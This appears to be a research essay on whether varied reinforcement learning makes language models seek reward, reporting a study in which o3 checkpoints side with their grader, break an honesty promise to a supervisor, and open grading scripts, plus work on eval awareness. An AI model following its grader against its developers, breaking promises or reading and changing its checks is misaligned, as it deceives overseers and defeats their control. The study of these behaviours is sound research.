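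A made-up example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of ten units of practice, and each unit doubles the frequency of whichever behavior earned reward, relative to other behaviors. Each environment has its own trick, which starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader checks.

| Environments | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for the general strategy | More common after training |
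|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | The trick, by about 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | The general strategy, by about 5 to 1 |

Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out much rarer.

The table assumes that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others. If a model learns to think about graders only when it writes code, practice in other environments doesn't strengthen that habit. The argument also applies to every other strategy that works in all environments, so reading the request carefully, checking the result and sincerely trying to do what the user wants would get ten doublings too.

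Reward-seeking differs from sincere effort on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels taught agents the intended goal, because the reward moved with the coin. A faulty grader has the opposite effect, because it rewards agents for satisfying the grader rather than doing what the developers intended. The faults that Yao and colleagues found in most of one collection may therefore matter more than its size, although some faults, such as a check that no answer can pass, favour neither strategy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect reward-seeking: it is a simple goal and needs no extra reasoning about how to achieve some further end.

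### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing boat that spins in circles for points, hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably catch it. Its behaviour would look exactly as intended.

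Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect such a model by changing what it believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and papers from a world where, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotation marks:

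Δ = logit R(grader: double, leadership: single) − logit R(grader: single, leadership: double)

R is the rate of double quotation marks, and logit R is log(R/(1 − R)), which keeps the measure from flattening out near 0% and 100%. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe two authorities who disagree, because a model that reads only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please those users.

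The researchers tested three coding style preferences. They also set the grader against users and, as a control, against fictional EU laws. About 4,600 documents described each authority's preference, so each copy of the model read about 9,200. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

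They then applied it to checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't just better at acting on whatever they had read.

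In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking its promise to be honest with a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the checkpoint may already have been acting as if the grader preferred finished tasks. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

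This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against other people's wishes. It comes from one training run, and the definition doesn't distinguish valuing approval for its own sake from seeking approval to protect another goal. It also compares less training with more, not narrow training with varied, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety.

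*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the effect in another model, Olmo 3, and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for the effect to appear. Either way, reward-seeking doesn't seem to be an automatic result of training on checkable tasks.

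To test the effect of variety directly, researchers could train copies of one model on either 100 or 10,000 environments, with either sound or faulty graders, while keeping the total number of attempts the same. If variety alone favours reward-seeking, Δ should be larger with 10,000 environments under both kinds of grader, but if the effect of variety depends on faulty graders, Δ should be larger only under those.

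### Varied training can spread wanted traits

The same mechanism could also help developers. OpenAI researchers rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and accepting correction, in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. They tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks, and the models beat a baseline with equal compute on over 80% of them.

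In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and data because OpenAI hadn't released the details of its own. In GPT-OSS-20B, 100 training steps improved the traits in fields left out of training and made it harder to corrupt the model by asking it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

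These experiments show that training can make a trait general without making the model think about graders. But a model that had learned that graders prefer honesty would also score well on honesty benchmarks. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to these models, using documents in which graders now prefer flattery, would help distinguish such a model from one that had learned honesty as a general trait.

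### From coloured spheres to file systems

Several lessons from game agents seem to carry over to larger training runs. In both settings, developers select tasks by difficulty instead of at random. Training on varied tasks helps agents with tasks they haven't seen, provided the variety covers what will change in the test. Both kinds of agent also receive their current goal as an input, although a goal written as a sentence leaves more room for interpretation than an XLand formula.

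Pretraining is the biggest difference between an XLand agent and a language model. The XLand agent started with random weights, so training had no reasoning about graders to strengthen, whereas a language model has already read about them. In the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no action displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which how common a behaviour is at the start affects how much training amplifies it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that reward can only evaluate the motives a model happens to try. The absence of reward-seeking in a game agent is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model will develop it.

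Language models can also recognise that someone is testing or training them. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often Olmo models mention this on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it trained on people's preferences between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate, even though vigji found no shift towards the grader in Olmo 3.

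A model may also keep track of its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated environments differently from those that are hard to cheat. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Held-out levels test a maze agent fairly because it can't behave differently for the test, but a language model's good results on held-out tasks may partly depend on its detecting that they are tests.

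Finally, an XLand agent could not change its goal formula or the program that scored it, so training could neither reward nor punish it for guarding a goal. A language-model agent often works on a computer that also holds its instructions, its notes and sometimes its grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints looked for the grading script and opened it in up to a third of attempts. Reading the script is less serious than rewriting it, but an agent that can find the script may also be able to change it.

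### How each view can read these results

The best evidence for the view that varied training produces general goal pursuit is that agents trained on generated tasks succeed on the live web and on other people's benchmarks. The patterns that Yao and colleagues describe, such as checking results and dropping plans that fail, are useful for almost any goal. The table of doublings also resembles the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which work on a general procedure helps with every task. If this view is right, larger and more varied runs should produce agents that depend less and less on having seen similar tasks.

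Defenders of the skills view can reply that reinforcement learning mostly rearranged what the models already had. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in conversation. Grader-following would then be one more triggered behaviour, though a flexible one, since the model takes account of what the grader rewards. Larger runs would add more such behaviours, and developers would have to look for them in each kind of task.

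People who think that the goal comes from outside the agent can point to the 9%. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise in most cases after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not committed to finishing tasks. But it took its goal from its beliefs about the grader, and it followed that goal even against the wishes of the company's leadership. It resembles the robot whose real goal is to satisfy whatever its touchscreen displays. In the promise test, where the grader and the leadership disagreed, a permanent goal of satisfying the grader predicted the checkpoint's choices better than obedience to the leadership did.
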